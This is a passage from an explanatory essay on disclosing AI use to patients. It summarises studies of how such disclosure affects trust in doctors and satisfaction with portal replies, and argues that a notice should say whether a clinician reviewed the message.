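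Participants wanted to know about AI in advance. One said of the scribe, "I would rather have the opportunity to know about it, think about it". Others asked who could see the data and whether they could check a note before it entered their record. Telling patients only that AI is in use doesn't answer those questions.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effect of disclosure on 1,276 American adults. Each saw an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One group's version didn't mention AI, while the others stated that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.88 without AI and between 3.61 and 3.66 with it. Ratings of competence and empathy were also lower with AI. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 without AI, 3.32 when it was used for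 administration, and about 3.15 when it was used for diagnosis or treatment.

These effects are small, and the differences between the three kinds of AI could be due to chance. Even a doctor who used AI only for paperwork lost some trust, perhaps because people reading a short advertisement had little else to judge by. Patients who have known their doctor for years may react differently. The experiment also can't show how patients would react to a legally required notice, because a line at the foot of a message is different from an advertisement that promotes AI.

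An experiment at Duke University, published in 2025, used messages closer to ordinary clinic messages. More than 1,400 members of a patient panel rated replies to invented portal questions. They slightly preferred the AI-drafted replies but were a little less satisfied when told that AI was the author. Over three quarters were satisfied whichever author the researchers named.

Telling patients that a routine message involved AI therefore seems to have little downside, and a clinic that hides its use of AI risks a larger loss of trust if patients find out after an error. Nobody's health was at stake in the Duke experiment, so it can't show how the man with the high potassium would have felt about a cheerful reply written by AI.

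A useful notice would tell the patient whether anyone had read the message before it was sent, which matters more to his safety than whether software wrote it. "AI wrote this explanation and no clinician has checked it. Call this number to speak to a nurse" gives him a reason to be careful and a way to get help. The notice can name a doctor who approved the text, but only if she actually read it.
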